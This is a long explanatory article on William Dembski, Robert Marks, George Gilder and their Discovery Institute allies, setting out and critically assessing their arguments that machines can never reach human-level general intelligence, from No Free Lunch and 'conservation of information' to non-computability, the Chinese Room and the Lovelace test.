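# William Dembski and the Discovery Institute's AI skeptics: Robert Marks, George Gilder and their allies

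## The people and how the group formed

Bruce Chapman and George Gilder founded the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle, in the early 1990s. Its best-known cause is intelligent design, the claim that features of living things show the work of an intelligence rather than unguided evolution. Mainstream biologists reject that claim. A large, well-tested body of evidence supports unguided evolution, and proponents of intelligent design have offered no tested account of what the designer did, when, or how.

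Some of the same people make a second claim, that machines will never match human intelligence. Most of the argument comes from the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, the electrical engineer Robert J. Marks, and Gilder, who writes about technology and economics. They usually argue against strong AI, which in philosophy means the view that a suitably programmed machine would have a mind, though they often use the term more loosely for any machine with human-level ability. Dembski also writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* as a computing machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability. He thinks it is "inherently unattainable".

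Rejecting intelligent design does not by itself answer the argument about machines, but the two developed together and share people and some mathematics.

### Dembski, Marks and Gilder

Dembski holds doctorates in mathematics from the University of Chicago and in philosophy from the University of Illinois at Chicago, and a divinity degree from Princeton Theological Seminary. His main contribution to intelligent design is a rule for inferring design from probability, which he set out in *The Design Inference*, a book that grew out of his philosophy dissertation. Good Catholic Books' blog post *Intelligent Design* (2009) summarizes the rule. It attributes an event to law if the event had to happen or very probably would, and to design only if the event was very improbable and also matches a pattern specified independently of it. It attributes all other events to chance, including improbable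 ones that match no such pattern.

Critics challenged Dembski's mathematics early. In *Response?*, Richard Wein (2002) disputed Dembski's handling of probability and the No Free Lunch theorems, and complained that Dembski had avoided his arguments. The group also uses these theorems, which concern search methods, in its case against AGI. Dembski has always been open about the religious side of the project. In an expert rebuttal defending intelligent design, Dembski (2005) wrote that it brings him religious insight, much as evolution does for some other believers.

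Dembski's quarrel with AI goes back at least to 1990, when he wrote in *Converting Matter Into Mind* that cognitive scientists had a conflict of interest. He said they were committed to explaining people as computers and needed large grants to do it, so they made promises they could not keep.

Marks built neural networks for a living. In a career summary for a lecture programme of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, Marks (2026) says he was the first president of its Neural Networks Council and edited its neural-network journal from 1992 to 1997. He co-wrote a book on training neural networks and has worked on sonar, radar and forecasting with funding from NASA, the Office of Naval Research and others. He still publishes engineering papers that use generative AI to fill in missing microwave measurements. In March 2020 he briefed two US senators' offices and the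 White House's deputy chief technology officer on AI and electronic warfare.

In the same summary, Marks calls large language models "incredible" and expects them to disrupt nearly everything. But he denies, most fully in his 2022 book *Non-Computable You*, that any computer will have emotions, creativity or understanding. His engineering record gives him authority on how networks work and where they fail, but rather less on whether understanding is a kind of computation, which is a question for philosophers as much as engineers.

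Gilder, who is neither a mathematician nor an engineer, made his name with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a defence of supply-side economics, and then as a forecaster of how chips and networks would affect business. He has written against AI's grander claims himself, but he has contributed more to the group through his conferences, where the institute's fellows appear alongside executives, investors and inventors who would otherwise have little reason to hear them.

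### Telecosm and the argument with Kurzweil

One of those conferences, Telecosm, met at Lake Tahoe in the fall of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leader in speech recognition, was about to publish *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He forecast that within thirty years or so people would scan their brains, upload them and live on as programs, and that machines would by then have far surpassed human ability. The philosopher John Searle, the biologist Thomas Ray and the biochemist Michael Denton answered him. Searle, who taught at Berkeley, had long argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Ray had evolved self-copying programs inside computers, and Denton was a critic of Darwinian evolution. Dembski moderated, as he recalled in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021).

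At the same conference, Kurzweil talked in a bar with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who came away alarmed that Kurzweil might be right. Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* ran in 2000, became one of the most widely read early warnings about machines displacing people. Dembski and his colleagues, by contrast, were sure Kurzweil was wrong.

Jay Richards, a philosopher and theologian at the Discovery Institute, turned the session into a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI* (2002). Searle, Ray, Denton and Dembski each had a chapter, and Kurzweil replied. The critics agreed on little beyond their opposition to Kurzweil. Searle and Ray had no stake in intelligent design, and Ray argued from evolutionary biology in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*. He criticized Kurzweil's grasp of quantum mechanics and loose use of the word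 "chaos", and said most evolutionary biologists would not treat technological progress as a form of evolution.

Dembski's chapter, "Kurzweil's Impoverished Spirituality", was a shortened version of *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), an essay he had published in the religious journal *First Things*. The chapter starts by defining a machine as a system of physical parts whose motions and modifications entirely characterize it. Replacing one part with a physically identical part therefore changes nothing, which Dembski called the replacement principle. He inferred that a machine's history does not matter, only its present state.

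Dembski then imagined an ax murderer whose brain, by some accident just before he dies, enters the same state as Mother Teresa's at her most charitable. He asked whether the murderer would then be a saint if people are machines. We judge virtue by what people have done, he wrote, and the machine view leaves that out. He also argued that God could not make himself known to a machine, because a machine that God had acted on would contain something beyond its physical parts. For a machine, "spiritual" could only refer to passing inner experience.

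Most of this concerns what believers would give up if they accepted Kurzweil's picture, which could be unwelcome and still true. The replacement principle also supports less than Dembski wanted. A perfect copy of a banknote is physically the same as a real one but is still counterfeit because of where it came from. Materialists can take people's pasts into account in the same way.

His separate case that people are not machines relied on gaps in neuroscience. He granted that brain activity accompanies anger. But he argued that to explain why one listener hears an insult and another a joke, a scientist has to talk about what the remark meant, and nobody had reduced meaning to brain activity. That was a fair description of the science in 1999. A full reduction is still missing, but that doesn't show that none exists.

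Denton argued from biology that a machine's parts exist before the whole and keep their properties when removed, while the parts of an organism form one another. His example was the protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into its working shape through interactions across the whole molecule, so no stretch of it has its final form alone. Organisms also copy and repair themselves and grow from a single cell. If living things differ in kind from machines, and every known mind belongs to a living thing, then progress with machines is no reason to expect a machine with a mind.

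Denton's distinction between machines and living things fits poorly with Dembski's essay. Dembski defines machines in a way that includes organisms, and he attributed people's reluctance to call organisms machines to nineteenth-century Romanticism. He instead distinguishes the physical from something that is not physical, and one could accept either man's distinction while rejecting the other's.

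Denton's distinction between organisms and machines has support well outside the institute. In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson also argued that they are different kinds of system, because an organism's purposes are its own while a machine's come from its maker or user. This difference does not settle whether a mind needs an organism.

Kurzweil's printed answer to Denton addressed that gap. He said that machines are modular because engineers have built them that way, and that nothing prevents engineers from adopting the organism's methods. He repeated the point in an online debate in July 2002, ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), where he said there was "nothing inherent in biological systems that cannot be emulated with nonbiological systems". The host was the International Society for Complexity, Information and Design, which The NESS (2008),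 a skeptics' group, described as an intelligent-design think tank with Dembski among its fellows. Kurzweil was promising future engineering. Still, Denton had shown a difference between organisms and the machines of his day, and he needed a reason why nobody could ever eliminate it.

Kurzweil replied to Dembski that people experience patterns, not matter as such. On this view a mind is also a pattern, and a complex enough computer could carry it. He closed by joking that if Dembski's "extra-material stuff" existed, he would like to know where to get some. Dembski answered in *The Primacy of the First Person*, written that same July, that Kurzweil already had it, because the "I" who was asking was the stuff in question. Dembski compared the brain to a book, arguing that a book informs only when somebody reads it and a brain thinks only when a mind connected to it does the reading. The comparison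 didn't settle the disagreement, because it assumes a reader separate from the text, which was the point in dispute.

The rest of the rejoinder matters more for what came later. Dembski conceded that he should have written a more technical critique, and he laid out Kurzweil's case in seven steps. The first three concern evolution: an unguided material process produced human minds, it worked by variation and selection, and computers can run something similar. The other four concern the claim that computers will soon match the brain's complexity and, given the right programs, overtake it. Dembski used intelligent design to argue against the first three and claimed the other four were suspect even without it. He said evolutionary programs succeed only when an engineer has carefully fitted the algorithm to the problem, especially the way it scores candidate solutions.

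He also listed things he had not seen such methods do: understand language above the level of a three-year-old, compose a Chopin prelude, or invent a device that needs all its parts in place to work. Chatbots passed that level of language understanding about two decades later. Dembski wrote in 2002 that he was losing no sleep over the possibility, and in Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003) he called Kurzweil's forecast "a pipe dream".

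### From search theory to the Walter Bradley Center

Dembski was then a research professor at Baylor University in Texas, where Marks also came to teach after years at the University of Washington. During the 2000s they began writing together about how a search algorithm finds a good solution among many bad ones, and how much of its success comes from its designers. They first used this work to criticize Darwinian evolution. In 2017 they and Winston Ewert collected it in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*. In 2022 Dembski, Marks and Samuel Haug published a paper in an IEEE journal about a related problem, the explosive growth of contingencies, and its implications for AGI. Dembski and Marks came to believe that no general problem-solving algorithm can exist.

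The institute launched the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence on July 11, 2018, with Marks as director. Dembski could not attend, so Marks read out his remarks, which the center's website later published as *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*. Dembski thanked Chapman and the institute's Steven Buri for making the center a full program, and John West for working through the details. Bradley, who died in 2025, was a materials engineer at Texas A&M and Baylor. He co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), an early text of the intelligent-design movement, and helped coconut farmers in poor countries sell their husks as industrial fiber.

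Dembski told the audience that out-arguing Kurzweil, or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would not be enough, and that the center should "do and build". He wanted it to work on education, on keeping one's peace of mind around devices, and on technology and business for the developing world. He saw "zero evidence" that machines would reach human intelligence, but he worried that people would come to think of themselves as machines. Ordering screens at McDonald's did not trouble him, because they had replaced work that barely taxed a human mind, and he thought people should look for harder work and the schooling to do it. He also admitted that the arguments against reducing minds to machines, which drew on consciousness, language, Gödel's theorem and other subjects, were not all equally good.

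The Bradley Center's *About the Center* page keeps most of this program. The center promises research on the limits of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and its list of research areas includes, as a fact, that computers cannot perform nonalgorithmic operations. A center that treats its main conclusion as settled before the research begins is doing advocacy. Its arguments may still be sound, and one has to check each of them.

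The Bradley Center publishes Mind Matters, a site with news, essays and podcasts. Marks runs the center and writes regularly for the site, while Dembski does neither. Dembski's 2021 biography on the site lists him as a founding and senior fellow of the Center for Science and Culture, the institute's intelligent-design arm, and a distinguished fellow of the Bradley Center. He contributes theory but spends much of his time on educational software and a newsletter, where he groups his essays on design and AI under a single heading.

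### COSM and the wider circle

Gilder's conferences returned in 2019 as COSM, a technology summit that the institute hosts. Its speakers have included people who don't share the group's skepticism about AI. Marks shared a panel at an early session with Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Kurzweil has argued his case there in person.

The allies who appear there and on Mind Matters come from several fields. Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon, argues that the mind is more than the brain. He hosted Dembski on a podcast, Mind Matters (2025), to discuss *Minding the Brain*, a collection that Marks co-edited and Egnor contributed to. George Montañez teaches computer science at Harvey Mudd College and works on machine learning. Richards, who now also holds a post at the Heritage Foundation, bases his case on free will. In the 2002 debate he said that people know their own freedom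 more surely than they could know any theory that denied it. According to Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* (2019), he called Kurzweil's vision "arresting" but fictional at the first COSM. Erik Larson, a programmer and philosopher, wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), whose case about AGI does not depend on intelligent design. Dembski reviewed the book in a series of posts on Mind Matters.

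Dembski spoke at COSM in 2023, on a panel with Marks and Montañez that offered three views of AI's limits. At the same meeting, Kurzweil said AI was on course for human-level intelligence by 2029, according to Mind Matters' *COSM 2023 Now on YouTube!* On October 31, 2024, Dembski, Marks and Gilder appeared together in Bellevue, Washington, in a session called "It's Just an Apparition: Unmasking AI Hype". COSM's program listed Marks and Gilder by their institute roles and Dembski only as a mathematician and philosopher.

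COSM's *2026 Agenda*, published before the November meeting in Arizona, does not list Dembski. It lists Gilder for several sessions and Marks for a panel, moderated by Richards, on whether human creativity is irreplaceable. The speakers were subject to change, and one missing name is poor evidence that Dembski has broken with the group.

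## Dembski and Marks on why no general problem-solver can exist

Dembski and Marks built their case on a theorem from "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization", a 1997 paper by the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready about programs that look for good solutions among many candidates. Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, so even a sophisticated method does no better than picking candidates at random.

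Suppose three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a searcher wants to find a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If the first box holds a 0, four ways remain, and two of those put a 1 in the second box. The same is true of the third box. What the searcher has seen therefore doesn't help in choosing the next box, and a clever rule does no better than picking at random. Wolpert and Macready showed that this holds for any finite number of candidates, as long as the method never checks one twice.

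All this depends on giving the eight fillings equal weight. If whoever fills the boxes tends to put the same digit in neighboring ones, a 0 in the first box is a good reason to skip the second. A method that uses this pattern will beat chance on such problems but do worse than chance where neighbors tend to differ. So the theorem allows many good search methods for problems that have something in common.

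### Conservation of information

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and Marks used this result to measure, in bits, how much a search improves on blind search. They express the difficulty of a problem as −log2 p bits, where p is the probability that a blind search succeeds. A better search that succeeds with probability q gains log2(q/p) bits, which they call active information.

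One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered zero to nine. Learning that every digit in the combination is even cuts the possibilities from 100,000 to 3,125, one thirty-second of the original number, so the tip provides five bits of information. The tip has to be true, because somebody who tries only odd digits on a lock whose digits are all even will never open it.

Dembski and Marks argued that such bits always have a source, and that people tend to overlook it. They discussed a program, which they traced to the biologist Richard Dawkins, that starts from random letters and soon arrives at Shakespeare's line "Methinks it is like a weasel". In their version, the program keeps each correct letter and redraws the rest, which it can do only because the programmer has given it the line to check against. Raw speed is a poor substitute for such help, since by their reckoning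 doubling a computer's speed adds only one bit to what it can search in a given time, and running 1,024 machines in parallel adds only ten.

In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) next considered how hard it is to find a good search in the first place. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and the searcher may open only one. Blind search succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so this is a ten-bit problem. A search that succeeds half the time has log2(512), or 9 bits, of active information. One such search is to flip a coin between two boxes, one of which holds the prize. But only one pair in 512 includes the right box. Somebody who picks a pair at random and then flips the coin wins with probability 1/512 × 1/2, or 1/1,024, the same as in blind search.

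The general rule, which Dembski and Marks call conservation of information, follows from simple arithmetic. If a collection of searches succeeds with probability p on average, the share that succeed with probability at least q cannot be larger than p/q, because a larger share would pull the average above p. Finding one of these better searches by luck therefore takes at least log2(q/p) bits of information, which is as much as the better search contributes.

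Dembski gave a plainer account in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012). A treasure map makes a buried chest easy to find, he wrote, but every spot on the island has a possible map marking it, and the seeker must first find the right one. Having to find the right aid first can also make success less likely than searching without one. Rolling a die finds one item out of six with probability 1/6. Dembski imagined six machines, each of which delivers a different favorite item half the time. The probability of randomly picking the machine that favors the wanted item and then getting that item from it is only 1/12.

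The information cost depends heavily on the assumed source of the searches. In the 2010 paper, Dembski and Marks consider every possible way of spreading probability over the boxes and treat all of them as equally likely. With the same 1,024 boxes and the same prize, their formula makes the share of searches that succeed at least half the time (1/2)^1,023, so the cost is 1,023 bits instead of 9. Both figures assume that somebody draws the search blindly. Dembski and Marks defend equal odds with Bernoulli's old principle that people who know nothing about a set of possibilities should treat them as equally likely. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but we can learn little from it about how engineers arrive at their methods.

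Dembski restated the idea as a law of nature in a 2025 monograph for BIO-Complexity, a journal sympathetic to intelligent design. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares the law to the second law of thermodynamics, since both rule things out and neither explains how anything gets built. The monograph opens with the claim that evolutionary programs output only information that someone programmed into them. A critic in the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2* called that untrue and recalled a program that found a solution Sal Cordova, a defender of the claim, had failed to find.

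The two sides mean different things by "programmed in". A programmer who writes a scoring rule determines which answer is best, but may not know what that answer is. For AI, the programmer's not knowing matters more, because a machine that finds what its makers could not find is useful wherever its information came from.

### The master algorithm

Dembski carried the argument over to AI in his 2018 remarks for the Bradley Center's launch. It runs roughly as follows:

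1. AI consists of algorithms that each solve a narrow, well-defined problem, and a library of them is not a general intelligence.
2. To match people, AI needs a master algorithm that picks the right method for whatever problem comes up.
3. Under No Free Lunch and conservation of information, every algorithm has to suit particular problems, and this includes a master algorithm.
4. But a master algorithm must be perfectly general.
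5. So there can be no master algorithm, and machines will not match people.

Dembski said that people do have this general ability, and he credited Descartes with seeing the difference in 1637. Descartes had argued that a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas intelligence is a "universal instrument" for all occasions. Dembski was inconsistent about how much he had proved. He said the theorems demonstrate that universal problem-solvers do not exist, but he also said he was not claiming they were impossible, only that nobody had made any progress.

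The theorem rules out a "perfectly general" problem-solver in the sense of a method that beats chance on average over every problem that mathematics allows. But a machine that matches people only needs to do well on the problems people can solve, which is a far smaller set. For example, almost all possible strings of digits have no pattern, so nobody can predict their next digit.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this point precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string with a pattern has a short program, but a random string usually has to be written out in full, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. They showed that real-world data compress far better than that by using trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range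 of ordinary datasets.

They then tested whether one kind of learner could exploit this across unrelated subjects. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each row into a small picture, and gave the pictures to a network designed for photographs. The network learned to classify them well, even though they had none of the visual structure it was built to use. They also found a bias toward simple patterns in language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas, and even untrained models gave higher probability to simple sequences.

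One calculation by Goldblum and colleagues bears directly on the master algorithm. Suppose a program has 100 million candidate models and chooses whichever does best on 20,000 test examples. With more than 99% probability, the winner's error on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test, even though it was picked from so many. So a machine can match method to problem by trying the methods out. This does not guarantee that any of the candidates is good, and the researchers note that the networks of the time failed at some simple problems with a recursive structure. But they say outright that nobody should use the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that machine learning or science cannot be largely automated.

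Dembski could answer, correctly, that a preference for simple patterns is itself information that somebody had to build in. But this single preference requires little information and helps with airline delays, photographs and number sequences, and a general problem-solver would need something like it. Dembski and Marks granted in 2009 that some methods "perform well on a wide spectrum of problems", and saw no conflict with their theorems because programmers had supplied the knowledge. They gave no reason why that spectrum must stay narrower than the range of problems humans can handle.

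The programmer doesn't have to supply all of the information, either. In another version of the 1,024-box example, two boxes have red lids, and in a hundred earlier rounds the prize was always under a red lid, though the red lids were in different places each time. A program that keeps records and looks for regularities will now choose a red box and win about half the time, even if its author never thought about lids. Conservation of information still holds, because the program gained its 9 bits from the earlier rounds. Dembski and Marks allow for this kind of learning, and listening to a safe's tumblers is one of their examples of a legitimate source of information. They show that a machine must get its information from somewhere, but they set no limit on how much it can get.

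The theorem also applies to people. Wolpert and Macready's proof covers any rule for choosing the next candidate from what the searcher has seen so far, whether a computer, a brain or a soul follows it. It would even cover a rule that no computer could carry out. Dembski can exempt people only if they have information that did not come through the search. He holds that they receive some from outside, but the theorem cannot establish this, so he has to argue for it separately.

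### Wolpert, Häggström and Dembski's replies

Wolpert himself objected to Dembski's use of the theorem, though over evolution, not AI. In a review of Dembski's book *No Free Lunch* (2002), he called its arguments "fatally informal and imprecise" and said the book was "written in jello". He also pointed out that the theorem concerns a search on a fixed problem. Species alter one another's circumstances as they evolve, so the problem they face keeps changing. The blog post *Icons of ID* (2004) charged that Dembski had first given the theorems a major role in his case against Darwin, then changed his position once critics found the flaw.

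In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2005) objected to the averaging in Dembski's model and concluded that the argument had no relevance to evolutionary biology. In a typical case drawn from all possible ones, changing one letter of a genome would be as dangerous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Real organisms survive most small changes, and natural selection can exploit that kind of structure. Häggström's objection applies to AI almost unchanged, since the master algorithm argument relies on the same average. Wolpert's point about moving problems is harder to apply to AI.

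Dembski replied by asking where the structure came from. In 2005 he emailed a draft called "Searching Large Spaces" to a list of his critics, including Wolpert and Dawkins. *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005), by one of the recipients, described it as an assertion "with math" that he had been right all along. That year he also answered the biologist H. Allen Orr in a blog post, which the Japanese wiki page *NFL定理をめぐるDembski* reproduces. Dembski said his book had already dealt with species that evolve together, and that they do not escape what he calls displacement. A good search, he argues, removes one problem only by raising the problem of how to find that search. He held to this in 2022, when he wrote in answer to the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information".

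Displacement is a better argument than the original appeal to No Free Lunch because it does not depend on real problems being random. But it concerns where a search method comes from, not what the method can do. Dembski disputes the origin in the case of evolution, but there is no mystery about it in the case of AI. Engineers designed the systems, people wrote most of the text used to train them, and further information comes from experiments, cameras and users. Someone could therefore accept the whole displacement argument and still expect AGI.

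### Domain specificity and the virtual railroad

By 2024 Dembski was relying less on theorems and more on what AI systems could and could not do. He wrote that adding programs for Minecraft and another game to a chess program would not enable it to learn a fourth game. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but Dembski objected that its method needs a game that can be represented entirely inside a computer and has a clear measure of good play. Language models impressed him more, because people use language for nearly everything, but he counted them as domain specific too. He added that they train on hundreds of billions of words, whereas a child who heard speech nonstop until the age of ten would hear about one billion.

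These are observations about particular machines, so they may not hold for better ones. Language is also very broad to count as a single domain. A system that works only in language can still deal with tax law, chemistry and software, so the restriction seems to exclude little besides physical skill and perception. Dembski's complaint about AlphaZero was stronger, because most human work isn't scored the way a game is.

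Dembski had a related worry about cheating. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk tells how Tesla's engineers failed to get a car through a difficult stretch of road in Los Angeles and finally got someone to paint lane markers on it. Dembski says Marks calls a road system rebuilt to suit machines a "virtual railroad". Without one, Dembski wrote, fully automated cars still faced too many unpredictable dangers. He doubted they would ever cope with the back roads of West Virginia, where Marks comes from, or with Moldova, where a guide told a visitor that drivers settle the right of way by eye contact.

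Driverless taxis are now evidence against much of this. By 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars share ordinary streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and the cities did not rebuild those streets for them. Waymo does choose where it operates, maps the streets in detail beforehand, and has staff who can send a car guidance remotely when its software has trouble. Marks could fairly call that a great deal of preparation, but it did not require the changes to the driving environment that Dembski feared. Driving on West Virginia's back roads is still a fair test of the technology.

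### "Zero headway" since 2018

In 2018 Dembski said AI's practitioners had made "zero headway" on a master algorithm. That was a little harsh even then, since AlphaZero had used one learning method for three games, though it had to train separately for each. The claim is now plainly wrong, because a single model can draft a contract, repair software, describe a photograph and prove new theorems, and it infers from the request which task to do. Its developers did not write a separate program for each task and a switch to choose among them.

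The Remote Labor Index gives a rough measure of the change. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and the index measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Freelance projects vary widely and seldom have a clear-cut score, so this is progress on the kind of work that Dembski thought self-play could not reach.

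It is still well short of AGI as he defines it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying which findings mattered.

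Dembski can reasonably cite those results against anyone who says AGI has arrived. They are weaker support for his claim that it never will, because No Free Lunch applied equally when the best agent scored 2.5%, and it gives no reason to expect progress to stop at 41.3%.

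## Marks, Gilder and Dembski on what computation cannot supply

Marks also has an argument against AI that does not use the search theorems. He holds that some human abilities are not computations at all, so faster chips and more data will never reproduce them. Marks (2022), in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from his book *Non-Computable You*, starts from the idea of an algorithm, a step-by-step set of instructions. The argument has four steps:

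1. Computers can only carry out algorithms.
2. Some tasks have no algorithm, so no computer can do them.
3. Creativity, understanding and sentience (the capacity to feel) are like this.
4. So no AI will ever have them.

Marks is right that computers only carry out algorithms. Language models do too, producing every word by a long series of multiplications and additions, usually with a random draw at the end. But he goes too far when he adds that computers only do what humans program them to do, because a neural network's behavior also depends on its training data.

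In *Cannot Compute*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Salvo*, Marks extends the argument to future machines. He appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, the widely accepted view that an idealized computer Alan Turing described in 1936 can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. If that machine cannot do something, no later computer can either.

### The halting problem

Turing proved that some tasks have no algorithm. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

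Suppose somebody has written such a program, H. It is then easy to write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program can exist.

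Marks gives two more examples in Salvo. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the number 3, and no program can work out, for every large file, how far it can be compressed. The mathematics is sound, but people have no general method for these tasks either. For example, mathematicians know how to write a program that will stop if the Riemann hypothesis is false and run forever if it is true. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Nobody could say whether the program would stop until November 2026, when a mathematician working with an AI model found the answer.

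Turing's theorem therefore gives no example of something people can do that computers can't. Marks needs separate evidence that creativity, understanding and sentience have no algorithm.

### Experience, understanding and creativity

Marks's main example is tasting a lemon. He argues that nobody can convey the taste to a man born without taste or smell, however much chemistry they teach him. If nobody can explain the experience, Marks says, nobody can write a program that duplicates it. He makes the same point about the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist.

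The example shows that knowing about an experience is different from having it. But people can produce things they can't describe. Parents who can't describe the taste of a lemon still have children who can taste one. Whether a computer could have experiences depends on what gives rise to them in brains, which nobody knows yet.

Marks calls both the taste of a lemon and the halting problem "non-computable", which makes the argument look more mathematical than it is. The halting problem has a right answer for each program, and Turing proved that no procedure can find that answer for every program. A taste isn't an answer to a question, so Turing's proof doesn't apply to it.

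To argue that computation cannot supply understanding, Marks uses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. In Marks's version, Searle sits in a room full of file cabinets and receives questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He finds a card with the same question on it, copies out the answer and passes it through a slot. People outside think he knows Chinese. Marks says that IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, worked in the same way, with Wikipedia in place of the file cabinets.

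Searle's version is harder to dismiss than the one with cabinets. No set of cabinets could hold an answer to every question, and language models routinely answer questions nobody has asked before. In Searle's version, the man has rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and these could be the rules of any program, including a language model. The standard reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. Philosophers remain divided on this.

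Dembski finds Searle's argument persuasive and adds his own thought experiment, in which people run a program by opening and closing doors. He thinks it "bonkers" to suppose this could produce consciousness. But a neuron firing looks no more like a thought than a door closing does, and brains evidently think. Searle believed that brains produce minds through ordinary biology, so his argument does not support the nonphysical mind that Dembski defends.

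These arguments about experience and understanding put no limit on what a machine can do. In *Get a Sneak Peek of the New Non-Computable You Audiobook*, Marks grants that AI may imitate love and other human traits, and denies only that it will feel anything. An AI that felt nothing could still diagnose patients as well as a doctor. Yet Marks predicts that AI will never replace physicians, attorneys, military strategists or design engineers. The argument about creativity matters most for that prediction, because a lack of creativity would show in a machine's work.

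Marks tests for creativity with the Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. To pass, a machine must produce something that is not the result of a hardware fault and that its designers cannot explain, even with full knowledge of the design and time to study it.

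In Salvo, Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that baffled experts. He says AlphaGo was not creative, because DeepMind trained it to play Go and that is all it did. He adds that it could not even tell anyone the time. This is an objection to how narrow the program was, but the test is whether its makers can explain what it did. If "we trained it to do this" is enough of an explanation, no trained machine can ever pass. If the designers have to explain why a machine chose one move over another, large networks may pass often, because researchers can trace only part of what happens inside them. The test also makes creativity depend on what other people know, so Mozart would fail it if scientists could fully explain the brain.

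Marks's book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and his later enthusiasm for language models has not changed his verdict.

### Gilder on oracles and games

Gilder draws on Kurt Gödel as well as Turing. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In *Life After Google* (2018), Gilder takes this to mean that no logical system is self-sufficient and that a computer always depends on something outside it. In his 1938 dissertation, Turing imagined an "oracle" that supplies answers no algorithm could compute. Gilder gives this role to human programmers.

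Turing's oracle could solve the halting problem, which no programmer can do. Programmers do give computers axioms and goals, but these are ordinary information. Gödel's theorem doesn't show that people differ from machines either. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Marks quotes in support, argued that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given system cannot prove, so their minds cannot be such systems. But they can see that these statements are true only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that people can always tell whether a system is consistent.

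Gilder's second book on the subject, *Gaming AI: Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs* (2020), has a better argument. In chess or Go, he points out, the symbols, such as stones on a board, refer to nothing outside the game, so a computer can play against itself millions of times and never be wrong about the position. Elsewhere symbols refer to things, and somebody has to interpret them, an idea Gilder took from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Gilder also sees AI as a tool that makes its users more productive, and he expects this to create more work, as earlier machines did.

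His distinction helps explain why AI has advanced so fast in games and mathematics, but it may not set a permanent limit, since cameras and experiments can connect a computer's symbols to things in the world. His forecast about jobs does not depend on whether machines think, because employers will care about which tasks machines can do and what they cost.

### Dembski's oracle problem

Dembski uses the word "oracle" more loosely, for any outside source of insight. In his 2024 essay on AGI, he argues that people are the oracles of language models. People build the models and write their training data, and he says that even finished models will decay without a constant supply of new human information. He argues that a machine with this need can never leave people behind.

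He argues mathematically that neural networks occupy spaces with a fixed, finite number of dimensions, so everything they produce combines the same ingredients. Dembski adds that the combinations are convex, meaning they are weighted averages and always fall between the ingredients. He says this pulls the output toward "a point of mediocrity", and that creativity needs new dimensions.

A finite number of dimensions rules out very little. A color picture with a million pixels takes three million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The space of such pictures has three million dimensions, and it contains every picture of that size that anyone could take or paint.

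A network's outputs need not be averages either, because the network applies a nonlinear function between its layers, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Two units that do this can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. The inputs −1 and 1 both give 1, but the input halfway between them, 0, gives 0, while any average of the two outputs would be 1. Large networks have millions of such units.

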